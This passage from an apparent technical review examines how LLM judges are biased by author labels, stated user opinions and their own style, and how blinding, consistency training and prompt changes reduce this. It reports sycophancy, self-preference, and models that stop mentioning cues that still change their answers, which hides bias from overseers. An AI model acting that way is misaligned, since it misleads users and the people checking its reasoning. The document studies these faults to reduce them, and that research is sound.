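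In a second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and told the judge either that a selection was its own or that another language model had made it. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and whether the label was true made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label. For six of them, the "own" label raised scores above the unlabelled baseline and the "other" label lowered them. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "other" label.

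The effect was less consistent on full-length research proposals, whose style a separate model had evened out. The "own" label raised their overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered their feasibility scores by 0.12. Subtracting a fixed amount to correct for the label would therefore make the feasibility scores less accurate.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) found an even less consistent pattern in three newer models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. He gave each model four documents he had written, under filenames that named a person, a chatbot or nobody, and asked it to score the writing from 0 to 10. Each model scored each document under each filename 152 times. Compared with a neutral filename or his own first name, a chatbot's name lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Argon, and raised it by 0.12 for Sonnet.

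The effects on some individual documents were larger than those small averages. Sonnet scored one document 0.56 points lower when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, and another 0.75 points higher. Argon scored documents an average of only 0.05 points lower with the name Chen than with Sergey, but it scored one document 0.35 points lower and another 0.24 points higher. In a follow-up with 90 texts written by models, about 82% of the label-related variation in Sonnet's scores was specific to the document, compared with 36% to 38% for the other two judges.

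Popov had to put the filenames in the prompt because the service he used removed them from uploaded files. A small check with real uploads produced different effects, so the exact figures may not apply to other set-ups. Still, a judge with no bias on average can be biased in the debate a user cares about, and deleting the label works even if no one knows which side the bias favors.

### Anonymous answers in multi-agent debate

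*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studies a different kind of debate, one with no separate judge. Several copies of a model, called agents, answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote then decides the result. The researchers removed the labels that marked which answer was an agent's own and which came from its peers.

Choi and colleagues measure how an agent behaves after disagreeing with one peer:

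conformity = P(the agent adopts the peer's previous answer, given that they disagreed)

obstinacy = P(the agent repeats its own previous answer, given that they disagreed)

The two need not add up to 1, because the agent may switch to a third answer. High conformity is not necessarily sycophantic, since the agent may have had little confidence in its initial answer. Choi and colleagues use a model of belief to distinguish sycophancy from low confidence.

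In that model, an agent has a positive belief weight αₖ for each possible answer k. It draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities that sum to 1, and then picks an answer using those probabilities. On average, the chance of each answer equals its share of the total weight:

P(answer k) = αₖ ÷ (sum of all the belief weights)

After the exchange, the agent adds an identity weight w_self to its own previous answer and w_peer to the peer's. If the two answers differ and T is the new total weight, then:

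conformity = (α_peer + w_peer) ÷ T

obstinacy = (α_own + w_self) ÷ T

conformity − obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_self)] ÷ T

The first difference in the square brackets reflects what the agent already believed. The second is identity bias, the extra weight an answer receives because of who gave it.

Suppose an agent choosing between two possible answers starts with a belief weight of 2 on its own answer and 1 on its peer's. It gives itself an identity weight of 1 and the peer 3. The new weights are 2 + 1 = 3 for its own answer and 1 + 3 = 4 for the peer's, so conformity is 4/7, obstinacy is 3/7, and the difference is +1/7. The agent is now more likely to give the peer's answer, even though it started with more confidence in its own. With equal identity weights of 2, the new weights would be 4 and 3, and the difference would be −1/7.

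The identity bias coefficient is the difference with labels minus the difference without them. Here it is 1/7 − (−1/7) = 2/7, which equals (w_peer − w_self) ÷ T = (3 − 1) ÷ 7. A positive coefficient means the agent gives its peer extra weight, and a negative one means it favours itself. The two calculations agree because the identity weights add up to 4 both with and without labels. If hiding the labels also changed how much weight the agent gave the answers overall, the measured coefficient would include that change.

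The standard prompt labels one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. The anonymised prompt lists both as opinions from agents, in random order. Without the labels, the agent has no stated reason to weight the answers unequally. If the agents are copies of one model, differences in belief should also cancel out across many questions, because each agent was equally likely to have given either answer. The expected gap between conformity and obstinacy is then zero.

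Qwen2.5-32B had the largest gap, on the professional medicine questions in MMLU. With labels, its conformity was 0.800 and its obstinacy 0.192, a gap of 0.608. Removing the labels changed these figures to 0.512 and 0.488 and reduced the gap to 0.024. The identity bias coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 cases across five models and four sets of questions, and both exceptions came from Mistral 7B.

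Removing the labels did not close every gap. On the same medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B's gap went from +0.151 to −0.157, which is no nearer to zero. The model of belief does not explain a gap between identical agents who read shuffled answers, so this one may come from chance or an unnoticed cue.

Anonymity also made the Qwen agents better at resisting their peers' mistakes. The rate at which agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate of switching from a wrong answer to a peer's right one fell by only 14.9%. Yet accuracy stayed largely unchanged in the three models for which Choi and colleagues compared it. Both declines are relative and cover only disagreements, so they need not change many final answers.

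Choi and colleagues also prove that, in their model, anonymity does not raise expected accuracy. For example, an agent with belief weights of 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one has a two-thirds chance of being right. If it then adds a total weight of 4 to answers drawn from this same distribution, its expected chance of being right is (2 + 4 × 2/3) ÷ (3 + 4) = 2/3, as before. The exchange gives the agent no new information, with or without labels. The proof assumes that all the agents draw from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply to debaters of unequal ability.

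Sometimes the labels protect a right answer. In five cases that Choi and colleagues examined, a Llama agent kept its correct answer when it knew which one was its own, but abandoned it when the answers were anonymous. In four of these, the agent weighed its peers' anonymous answers equally and reached a wrong conclusion.

None of these figures estimates how much anonymity would help a separate judge, which has no earlier answer to bias it. But if the identity weights in the formula represent the importance a judge gives each debater, the formula suggests that removing the labels would make those weights equal, while the judge's prior belief would still affect the verdict.

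### Style and stance

Hiding the author's name fails if the judge can infer the author from the text. When Popov gave the 90 model-written texts a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts by its own model family 0.34 points higher than its general severity and the texts' quality would predict. Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than predicted, and Sonnet scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. Unlike the selections in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, these texts had a style that the judges may have recognised, or the judges may have favoured qualities that models from their own family tend to produce.

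Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested recognition more directly. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then judged their own answers against those of other models, with no author labels. The researchers kept only pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, because preferring it was then clearly a mistake. In these cases, judges that identified an answer as their own in a separate test were much more likely to prefer it (a correlation of 0.63).

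Replacing just two words in a judge's own explanation with synonyms weakened this bias. The synonyms came from a model that was not among the judges. After the edits, the judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival more often. The edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, and human raters considered the edited and original versions equal in quality, so it is unlikely that the judges were just reacting to worse writing.

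Mahbub and Feng expected to reduce the bias further by having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would sound like the judge. Self-preference increased instead. When the answers no longer differed in style, the judge picked the one it agreed with and also identified it as its own. Style still had a separate effect. When the researchers attached the judge's explanation to the rival's correct choice, the three stronger models became more willing to accept that choice.

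In a debate, an operator can disguise the writing but not the position. If debaters choose their own sides, a position can reveal who holds it. In a debate about animal testing, for example, a judge could guess without a label which argument came from a pharmaceutical company. Assigning sides at random prevents this, although the judge may still favour the side it already believes. Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can eliminate self-preference completely without separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct, and that a more realistic aim is to keep the judge from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

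The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than either debater. A separate model could also rewrite both arguments in a common style, but it might weaken one of them by accident. The small edits that Mahbub and Feng used carry less of that risk. Developers with access to the judge's internal activations can also try steering it against self-preference. Whichever method they choose, they should remove identifying remarks, such as "in my twenty years as a planner", unless the argument depends on them.

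### When the expertise is real

The label experiments assigned "expert" and "human" arbitrarily, so any change in the verdict counted as an error. Outside an experiment, an expert label may be true, and because experts are often right, hiding a true label removes useful evidence.

Suppose two people disagree about a question with two possible answers, and the judge cannot assess their reasoning. One is an expert who is right 80% of the time, and the other is a layperson who is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The expert is right and the layperson wrong in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, so the expert is right in 32 ÷ 44 ≈ 73% of their disagreements. A judge that is told who the expert is can match that rate by always siding with the expert, while a judge that isn't told can only guess. This advantage shrinks if the judge can check the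 arguments, and disappears if anyone can claim to be an expert.

Choi and colleagues tested whether hiding identities impairs the use of expertise. They instructed copies of Qwen2.5-7B to play different roles, including a doctor and a general assistant. On the medical questions, hiding identities reduced conformity to the doctor's answers from 52.2% to 34.8% and to the assistant's from 64.3% to 42.9%, a fall of a third in both cases. Since the agents had followed the doctor less than the assistant even when identities were visible, Choi and colleagues conclude that hiding them did not meaningfully impair the use of expertise in this set-up.

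That is weak evidence that hiding expertise is harmless. Both roles answered about 80% of the questions correctly on their own, so there was no superior knowledge to hide. The standard prompt distinguishes only between the agent's own answer and other agents' answers, and may never have revealed which agent was the doctor. The published rates exactly match 12 and 8 cases out of 23, and 9 and 6 out of 14, so the sample may also have been tiny. Choi and colleagues call for tests with larger and more realistic differences in expertise.

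Until such tests exist, it makes sense to treat a credential according to what it supports. If a cardiologist argues that a trial was unfair because the control group was older, the judge can assess that point without knowing who made it. If she reports that a complication is rare in her experience, her profession is part of the evidence. The operator can verify the credential and attach it to that claim alone, so that the other side can dispute whether her experience is relevant. The rest of her argument can stay anonymous.

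Where the operator can't separate the two, they can ask for one verdict without labels and, in a fresh session, another with verified labels. If the verdicts differ, the outcome may depend on trusting a particular person, and the user can decide whether that trust is justified.

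## Fine-tuning on data in which opinions carry no information

Blinding works only on opinions and labels that the operator can find and remove. Fine-tuning changes the judge instead. A developer trains the model further on examples in which a stated opinion doesn't help predict the right answer, so the model does best by ignoring it. If the training works, an opinion that remains in the prompt should no longer affect the judge's verdict. The developer needs access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service. Nearly all the evidence comes from models answering users, not from models acting as judges.

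### Claims with a random opinion attached

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They took examples from 17 public labeled datasets for tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A program turned each example into a claim. For a review labeled positive, "this review is positive" is a true claim and "this review is not positive" is a false one. The program then added a user's opinion that agreed or disagreed with the claim at random.

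A shortened example on their template, with invented details, looks like this:

> My name is Ana Ruiz. I'm a 52-year-old professor with a doctorate in linguistics. I disagree with the claim that "the plot was a delight" is positive sentiment. Do you agree or disagree with this claim? (A) Agree (B) Disagree

The target answer is (A) because the claim is true and the user is wrong, but in other examples the user is right. On average, users agree with half of the true claims and half of the false ones, so by Bayes' rule their agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. A model that copies the user gets 50% of these examples right, while one that knows the answers and ignores the user gets all of them right.

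Every user in the template is a professor with a doctorate, and about half of them are wrong. The data therefore train the model to disregard credentials as well as opinions. That helps a judge that reads unverified labels, but it could do harm where the expertise is real.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four of Google's Flan-PaLM models, which could already follow instructions and ranged from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. They mixed five parts of the new data with one part of ordinary instruction data to preserve what the models had learned earlier. A thousand training steps took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. More steps did not help, and sycophancy gradually began to return.

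### Why the model has to know the answer

Before training, Wei and colleagues tested each model on 100,000 examples with the opinions removed and discarded the examples it got wrong. A model can learn that a claim's truth is independent of the user's opinion only if it can determine whether the claim is true. Otherwise, its only training signal is that the target answer sometimes matches the opinion and sometimes doesn't, and it may learn to agree or disagree at random.

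The filter does less for a weak model, because a guess between two options is right half the time. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the claims and guesses the rest. Half of its guesses survive the filter, so:

share of guesses after filtering = (1 − k) ÷ (1 + k)

For a model that knows 80% of the answers, filtering reduces the share of claims in its training data that it can't assess from 20% to 11%. For a model that knows 10%, the share only falls from 90% to 82%.

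The experiments fit this explanation. One of the 62-billion-parameter models rejected false sums almost perfectly with the filter and behaved erratically without it. The 8-billion-parameter model did badly either way, and Wei and colleagues suggest that it had mostly been guessing.

The filter also requires an answer key, so a developer can't build this kind of training data from moral debates. They have to train the judge on questions with known answers and hope that it also ignores opinions on questions without them.

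### Opinion questions and false sums

Wei and colleagues tested this on questions without a correct answer, taken from surveys on natural language processing and philosophy and from a political quiz. Each prompt included a short biography that revealed the user's view. After the training, all four models matched the user's view less often, with reductions of 4.7% to 10.0%. The reductions were largest on the language-processing survey, whose prompts most resembled the training template. When the prompts contained no biography, the models showed no strong preference for the user's side before or after training, so the training changed how they reacted to the user rather than their own views.

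The second test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without an opinion in the prompt, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. When a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor agreed with a sum, the models tended to accept it. After training, the three larger models again rejected nearly every sum, although the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, always accepted them.

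The correct answer was always to reject the sum, so a model that had learned to reject all sums or to contradict every user would also have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums, because the models could not reliably recognise them even when no opinion was stated. These results all come from 2023 models that answered a user directly and did not compare two arguments. In preliminary checks, the commercial chatbots of the time, ChatGPT and Bard, did not show significant sycophancy.

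### Matching the model's own answer

Consistency training does not need an answer key. The developer records the model's answer to a prompt without an opinion, then trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt includes one. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) developed a simple version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Let x be the clean prompt, x′ the same prompt with a biasing cue, and y the original model's answer to x. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

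loss = −log P(y | x′)

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to all of y, including any written reasoning, after reading the cue. If P is 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6. If training raises P to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

Consistency training uses as its target the answer the model would have given if the operator had removed the stated opinion from the prompt. The model thus learns to ignore such opinions, which helps with those an operator would fail to notice. The loss does not reward improving on the target answer, so the model is also trained to reproduce any prior belief or error in it.

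Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 multiple-choice prompts in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer. The suggestion was sometimes right, because they wanted the model to ignore suggestions rather than contradict them. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. A control model received the same amount of training on its own answers, but with no suggestions in the prompts.

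They measured the effect of each cue as a difference in percentage points:

biased reasoning rate = P(the cued wrong answer, with the cue) − P(the same answer, without the cue)

The table shows some results on tasks the model was not trained on. The rows for "Are you sure?" and answer order instead count how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
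|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers that the model compares | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the average effect of the other eight cues by 37%. When every suggestion used the same phrase instead of one of many paraphrases, the average reduction on the other cues fell to 20%.

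Only the order test used the model as a judge. The model had to say which of two responses, one by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4, was better, and consistency training helped no more than the control did. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is harder to address because there is no biasing text for the model to ignore. It is also impossible to write a clean prompt, because the answers always appear in some order. An operator who uses a judge trained this way still has to present the arguments in both orders.

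The row about arguments is harder to interpret. In that test, the user passed on an argument for a wrong answer and said they did not know whether it was correct. The model accepted these arguments nearly as often after training as before. A judge should respond to arguments, so it is encouraging that training against opinions didn't make the model ignore them. But the training also didn't make the model much better at spotting bad arguments.

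The training slightly lowered accuracy on clean prompts, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as the control's 61.1%. Accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake. Anyone who trains a judge this way should therefore check that it still follows unusual instructions, such as applying a moral rubric that it would not use by default.

### Matching activations

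Developers with access to the model's internals can train on its activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt, instead of on its answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. If h(x′) stands for the activations of the model being trained on the prompt with the cue, and h₀(x) for the original model's activations on the clean prompt, the loss is:

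loss = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖² over layers and matching word positions

The loss covers only the text after the opinion, because only the text that both prompts share at the end counts as matching. Training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

To check whether matching activations would help, Irpan and colleagues first copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B as it processed a prompt with a wrong suggestion. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying them at a single layer raised it only to 65%, so the training covers all layers.

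In tests on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on answers and training on activations reduced sycophancy about equally, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. Answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo made worse training targets than fresh answers from the model being trained. A developer who replaces the model behind a judge should therefore generate new targets instead of reusing the old ones.

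Wei and colleagues discard questions that the model gets wrong, whereas Irpan and colleagues keep them and train the model to give the same wrong answer with and without the opinion. Because this consistency training doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong, it could work on moral debates, where nobody can say which verdicts are wrong. However, the users in Irpan and colleagues' training data always preferred an incorrect answer. Their opinions therefore carried information, and a model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. In debates, the developer can prevent this by having the user favour each side equally often.

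### Two refinements from 2026

Training on recorded answers can teach a model to imitate their wording without becoming much more robust. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. At each step, the model in training, called the student, writes its own answer to the prompt with the opinion. A frozen copy, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of that answer. The difference for one token is:

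difference = log P_student(token | prompt with opinion) − log P_teacher(token | clean prompt)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 after reading the opinion, while the teacher gives it 0.1 without the opinion. The difference in log-probability is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.8, and training makes that token less likely. The student writes new answers throughout training, so it receives corrections for mistakes it currently makes, not just examples of answers it gave before training.

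In tests on three models, users suggested wrong answers to 6,000 multiple-choice questions. The models gave the suggested answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after ordinary consistency training and 8.1% after the new version. These rates include mistakes the models would have made anyway, so the opinion's own effect is smaller. Ordinary consistency training also reduced ability, in one case lowering a mathematics benchmark score by 28 points, and the new version largely avoided such losses.

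When a judge explains its verdicts, training it to reproduce clean answers also teaches it not to mention the opinion, because clean answers never do. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on recorded answers mentioned cues less often, even when the cues had changed their answers. An operator reading the judge's reasons would therefore be less likely to notice any remaining bias.

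Their alternative, rate matching, ignores the wording and looks only at how often the model follows the cue. The model answers each prompt many times with and without the cue. If p is the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, and p_ref the share that match it when it is absent, each answer to the prompt with the cue earns:

reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

T is 1 if the answer matches the cue and 0 otherwise. With p = 40% and p_ref = 5%, a matching answer receives a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer receives −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

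Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B on prompts containing a misleading argument and tested them on other cues. On those cues, rate matching reduced cue-following as much as ordinary consistency training did for Llama, and more for GPT OSS. It mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention cues, except that GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. Rate matching was less effective than ordinary consistency training against the trained cue. It used 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for ordinary consistency training, but each question required 128 answers with the cue and 128 without.

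### Right suggestions lose their influence too

The tests so far show that consistency training makes models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but not whether the models can tell wrong suggestions from right ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether they can in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions with four methods: matching answers, activations, rates, or attention patterns (how much weight the model gives to each part of the text).

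To make the comparison between right and wrong suggestions fair, the test used questions that a model answered wrongly by itself, with either the correct answer or another wrong one as the suggestion. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about the same for each. Depending on the method, the drop for right suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

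The training objectives encourage this, since ignoring the cue minimises all of them. Even when a suggestion in the training data was right, the target was the model's own answer, which was often wrong. For Gemma, the target disagreed with 144 of the 239 correct suggestions.

This is a serious drawback for a chat assistant, because users are often right. It matters less for a judge, whose verdict should be independent of the user's opinion even when that opinion is correct. It would be harmful if the judge also gave less weight to testimony, new evidence or a good refutation, but Gupta and colleagues did not test whether it does.

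There is some evidence that making a model less sycophantic can also make it less responsive to good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measured how often models gave in to unsupported pressure and how often they revised an answer after receiving genuine evidence. Methods that reduced one often reduced the other, and the two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the models. Shapira and colleagues found that models that followed users more also tended to follow reliable sources more, with a correlation of 0.90 across open-weight models with and without simple measures against sycophancy. However, the model that Chua and colleagues trained remained almost as responsive to arguments as it was before training. The effect probably depends on the training data, so developers have to measure it for each judge.

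Gupta and colleagues also found that the effect of training depended on where the opinion appeared in the prompt. In their training data, it always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, matching activations or attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and matching answers made Llama slightly worse than it was before training. Someone asking for a verdict could easily add their opinion after the two arguments, where such training would barely help. Varying the opinion's position during training made matching answers work at the end of the prompt for both models, although it halved the benefit at the beginning for Llama.

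Rate matching appeared to transfer best to new kinds of cue, but for Gemma this was partly because the model developed a bias toward D, which it answered to 54% of questions without a cue. A model that answers D regardless of the prompt will seem unaffected by any suggestion of A, B or C.

The training reduced the influence of suggestions without removing the mechanism behind it. In the original models, a few attention heads carry suggestions to the answer. Resetting the same heads in the trained models to the state they have when the prompt contains no suggestion corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads. Suggestions may regain some of their influence if a developer later trains the judge for another purpose. Further training on harmless instructions made every model follow suggestions more often, including the original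 models, so it isn't clear that the benefit itself had worn off.

These were small models that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and a larger judge that reasons before its verdict may respond differently.

### Training a model to weigh reliability

Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of rewarding models for accepting right suggestions, but neither made the models selective. Both changed the answers that the model had to match. In one, the target shifted toward the suggested answer, as if the user had a fixed chance of being right. In the other, the target was always the correct answer. On Gemma, right and wrong suggestions both kept more of their influence.

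Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones, looks more promising. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on prompts claiming that most people favoured a certain answer, which was correct half the time. The model lost reward for following a wrong claim but gained nothing extra for agreeing with a right one. It became more accurate when the claims were misleading and performed as well as before when they were true. It also improved on prompts with appeals to authority or distracting text, neither of which was in the training data.

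*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) describes training with testimony that includes a stated reliability. The correct behaviour is to accept a claim when the source's reliability r exceeds the model's confidence p in its own answer. For a question with two possible answers, this rule follows from Bayes' rule. If the source contradicts the model, then:

odds that the source is right = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [r ÷ (1 − r)]

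These odds are greater than 1 exactly when r is greater than p. A model that is 70% confident should therefore accept a contradictory claim from a source that is right 80% of the time (the odds are 0.3/0.7 × 0.8/0.2 ≈ 1.7), but not from one that is right 60% of the time (0.3/0.7 × 0.6/0.4 ≈ 0.6).

Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, taught models to apply this rule with a slight bias toward keeping their own answer, but training them to imitate correct responses did not teach them the rule. The models relied more on a source's stated reliability than on its prestige, as a judge would need to do to use verified expertise without deferring to titles. However, the method requires an explicit reliability figure, which is rarely available for people who testify in a moral dispute.

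### When the clean answer is already sycophantic

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well when the cue is absent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) examine what happens when this assumption fails. They trained open models to misbehave in known ways, then applied seven forms of consistency training. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs, although the same training often reduced other kinds of misbehaviour.

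Five of the seven methods do not use a clean prompt at all. They generate training answers by:

- choosing the answer in which the model has the most confidence
- using a second model to choose among answers generated in different ways
- keeping answers that agree across formats, such as plain text and step-by-step reasoning
- having the model revise its own draft
- having the model score its own answer

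None of these methods removes the user's opinion from the prompt. If a model agrees with the user in every draft and every format, its sycophantic answers are consistent, and training on them can reinforce the sycophancy. These methods therefore can't be relied on to do what training against a clean prompt does.

The other two methods train a model to match the answers or the activations it produces on a clean prompt, as Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues did. Sycophancy rose by an average of 10.0 percentage points with answer-matching, but the results were mixed and the increase could be due to chance. It rose more consistently with activation-matching, by an average of 18.8 points, and 18 of 20 runs failed to reduce it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier results to their models, which were already sycophantic before consistency training, so even their answers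 to clean prompts were often sycophantic.

The risk seems smaller for instruction-tuned models, which most judges are. When Africa and Mani compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions (−0.2 points). However, this also means that the training did little to reduce sycophancy in the instruction-tuned versions overall.

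A judge's clean verdicts can have faults besides sycophancy. If the judge favours the longer argument or already believes one side, consistency training preserves that bias and makes it harder for anything outside the arguments to change it. Developers should therefore check the clean verdicts before training and exclude debates in which the verdict changes with the order of the arguments.

### From answers to verdicts

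No study appears to have trained a judge to ignore a user's opinion and then measured its verdicts with and without that opinion, although a longer search might find one. Researchers have trained judges for other kinds of consistency. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge whose training rewards verdicts that remain stable across evaluation settings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most fine-tuned judges were more robust than the models they came from, but JudgeLRM was less robust, apparently because it had learned biases from its training data. Researchers have also used preference tuning as a baseline when testing whether steering reduces self-preference, a separate bias.

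The closest work on contested values, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), describes training a model on paired political prompts with two rewards, one for treating both sides in a similar tone and one for being equally helpful to both. The model learned to hedge or refuse when trained with only the first reward, and to argue uncritically for whatever the prompt requested when trained with only the second. A judge whose instructions allow ties could similarly make its verdicts perfectly consistent by calling every debate a tie, so its training also has to reward choosing a side when one argument is clearly better.

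Rate matching could be adapted to debates fairly easily, because it can pull the rates for several prompts toward their average instead of toward the rate for a clean prompt. Suppose a judge votes for side A in 70% of its samples on a debate when the user favours A, and in 38% when the user favours B. The reward would push both rates toward their average of 54%, directly reducing the opinion shift. The same approach could work for the order of the arguments, where no clean prompt exists. Imran and colleagues describe this option but used a clean prompt as the reference in all their experiments.

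A fair test would train the judge on some debates and measure it on others, using new wordings of the opinion and placing it both before and after the arguments. It would also include a control judge trained on its own clean verdicts. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, this kind of control achieved two-thirds of answer-matching's benefit on Gemma for the trained cue, so some of the apparent effect of consistency training may come simply from fine-tuning a model on its own answers. The test should also compare the judge's selectivity before and after training, though in moral debates people would first have to agree on which refutations are decisive.

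## Warning the judge about bias in its instructions

A developer who cannot hide an opinion or retrain the judge can still change the judge's instructions. This takes little effort and works with any model, including commercial ones. The developer can either tell the judge which influence to ignore or instruct it to reach its verdict differently.

### Five kinds of instruction

The table gives an invented example of each kind, worded for a debate.

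| Kind of instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain warning | "The user may mention which side they favour. Ignore this." |
| Rubric fixed before reading | "Score each side from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and answering objections, then pick a winner." |
| Reasoning before the verdict | "Work through both arguments step by step before you name a winner." |
| Considering the opposite side | "Before you decide, write the best case for the side you expect to reject." |
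| Second pass with feedback | "Your verdict may have followed the user's opinion, for the reasons below. Reconsider it." |

Many judge prompts already warn vaguely about bias. The template in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) asks the judge to be as objective as possible and to disregard the order, length and source of the answers. But it ends with a claim that a certain percentage of people prefer one answer, which the warnings don't cover. Yin, Wu and colleagues give a specific warning about such claims in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). They describe the tendency to follow a majority, add that claims about majorities may be fabricated, and instruct the judge to "IGNORE any statements about what others believe or prefer".

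### Rubrics and written reasoning

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies, counting a minimal prompt as one of them. The others were a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning, judging in both orders, repeated verdicts from one model, verdicts from several models, a reference answer, and two combinations. He tested five judges on three sets of answer pairs:

- 400 pairs from MT-Bench, for which people had recorded their preferences
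- 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial attractions
- 375 pairs that he assembled to measure particular biases

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human or reference verdict under the minimal prompt, and how many percentage points four of the strategies added. In each cell, the first figure is for MT-Bench and the second is for LLMBar. "Combined" means a rubric and reasoning in one prompt, run in both orders.

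| Judge | Minimal prompt | Rubric | Reasoning first | Both orders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +4.7 / −1.5 | +7.5 / +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | +0.7 / −7.5 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +1.5 / −11.1 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
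| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +3.0 / −6.5 | +4.5 / −13.0 |

Reasoning first never lowered agreement, but it made a large difference only for Claude. Most changes of less than 4 or 5 points on MT-Bench could be due to chance. Part of Claude's gain came from calling fewer ties, which fell from 98 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs under the minimal prompt to 14 when it reasoned first.

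Judging in both orders did badly on LLMBar because Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, and every LLMBar pair has a right answer. In a debate, a tie is reasonable when the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, so the poor LLMBar results are no reason to stop checking both orders.

The four biases in the study are preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers, formatted text, and answers from the judge's own model family. None of them is a response to a stated opinion, so the results can't show whether a rubric or written reasoning keeps a judge from being swayed by its user's opinion.

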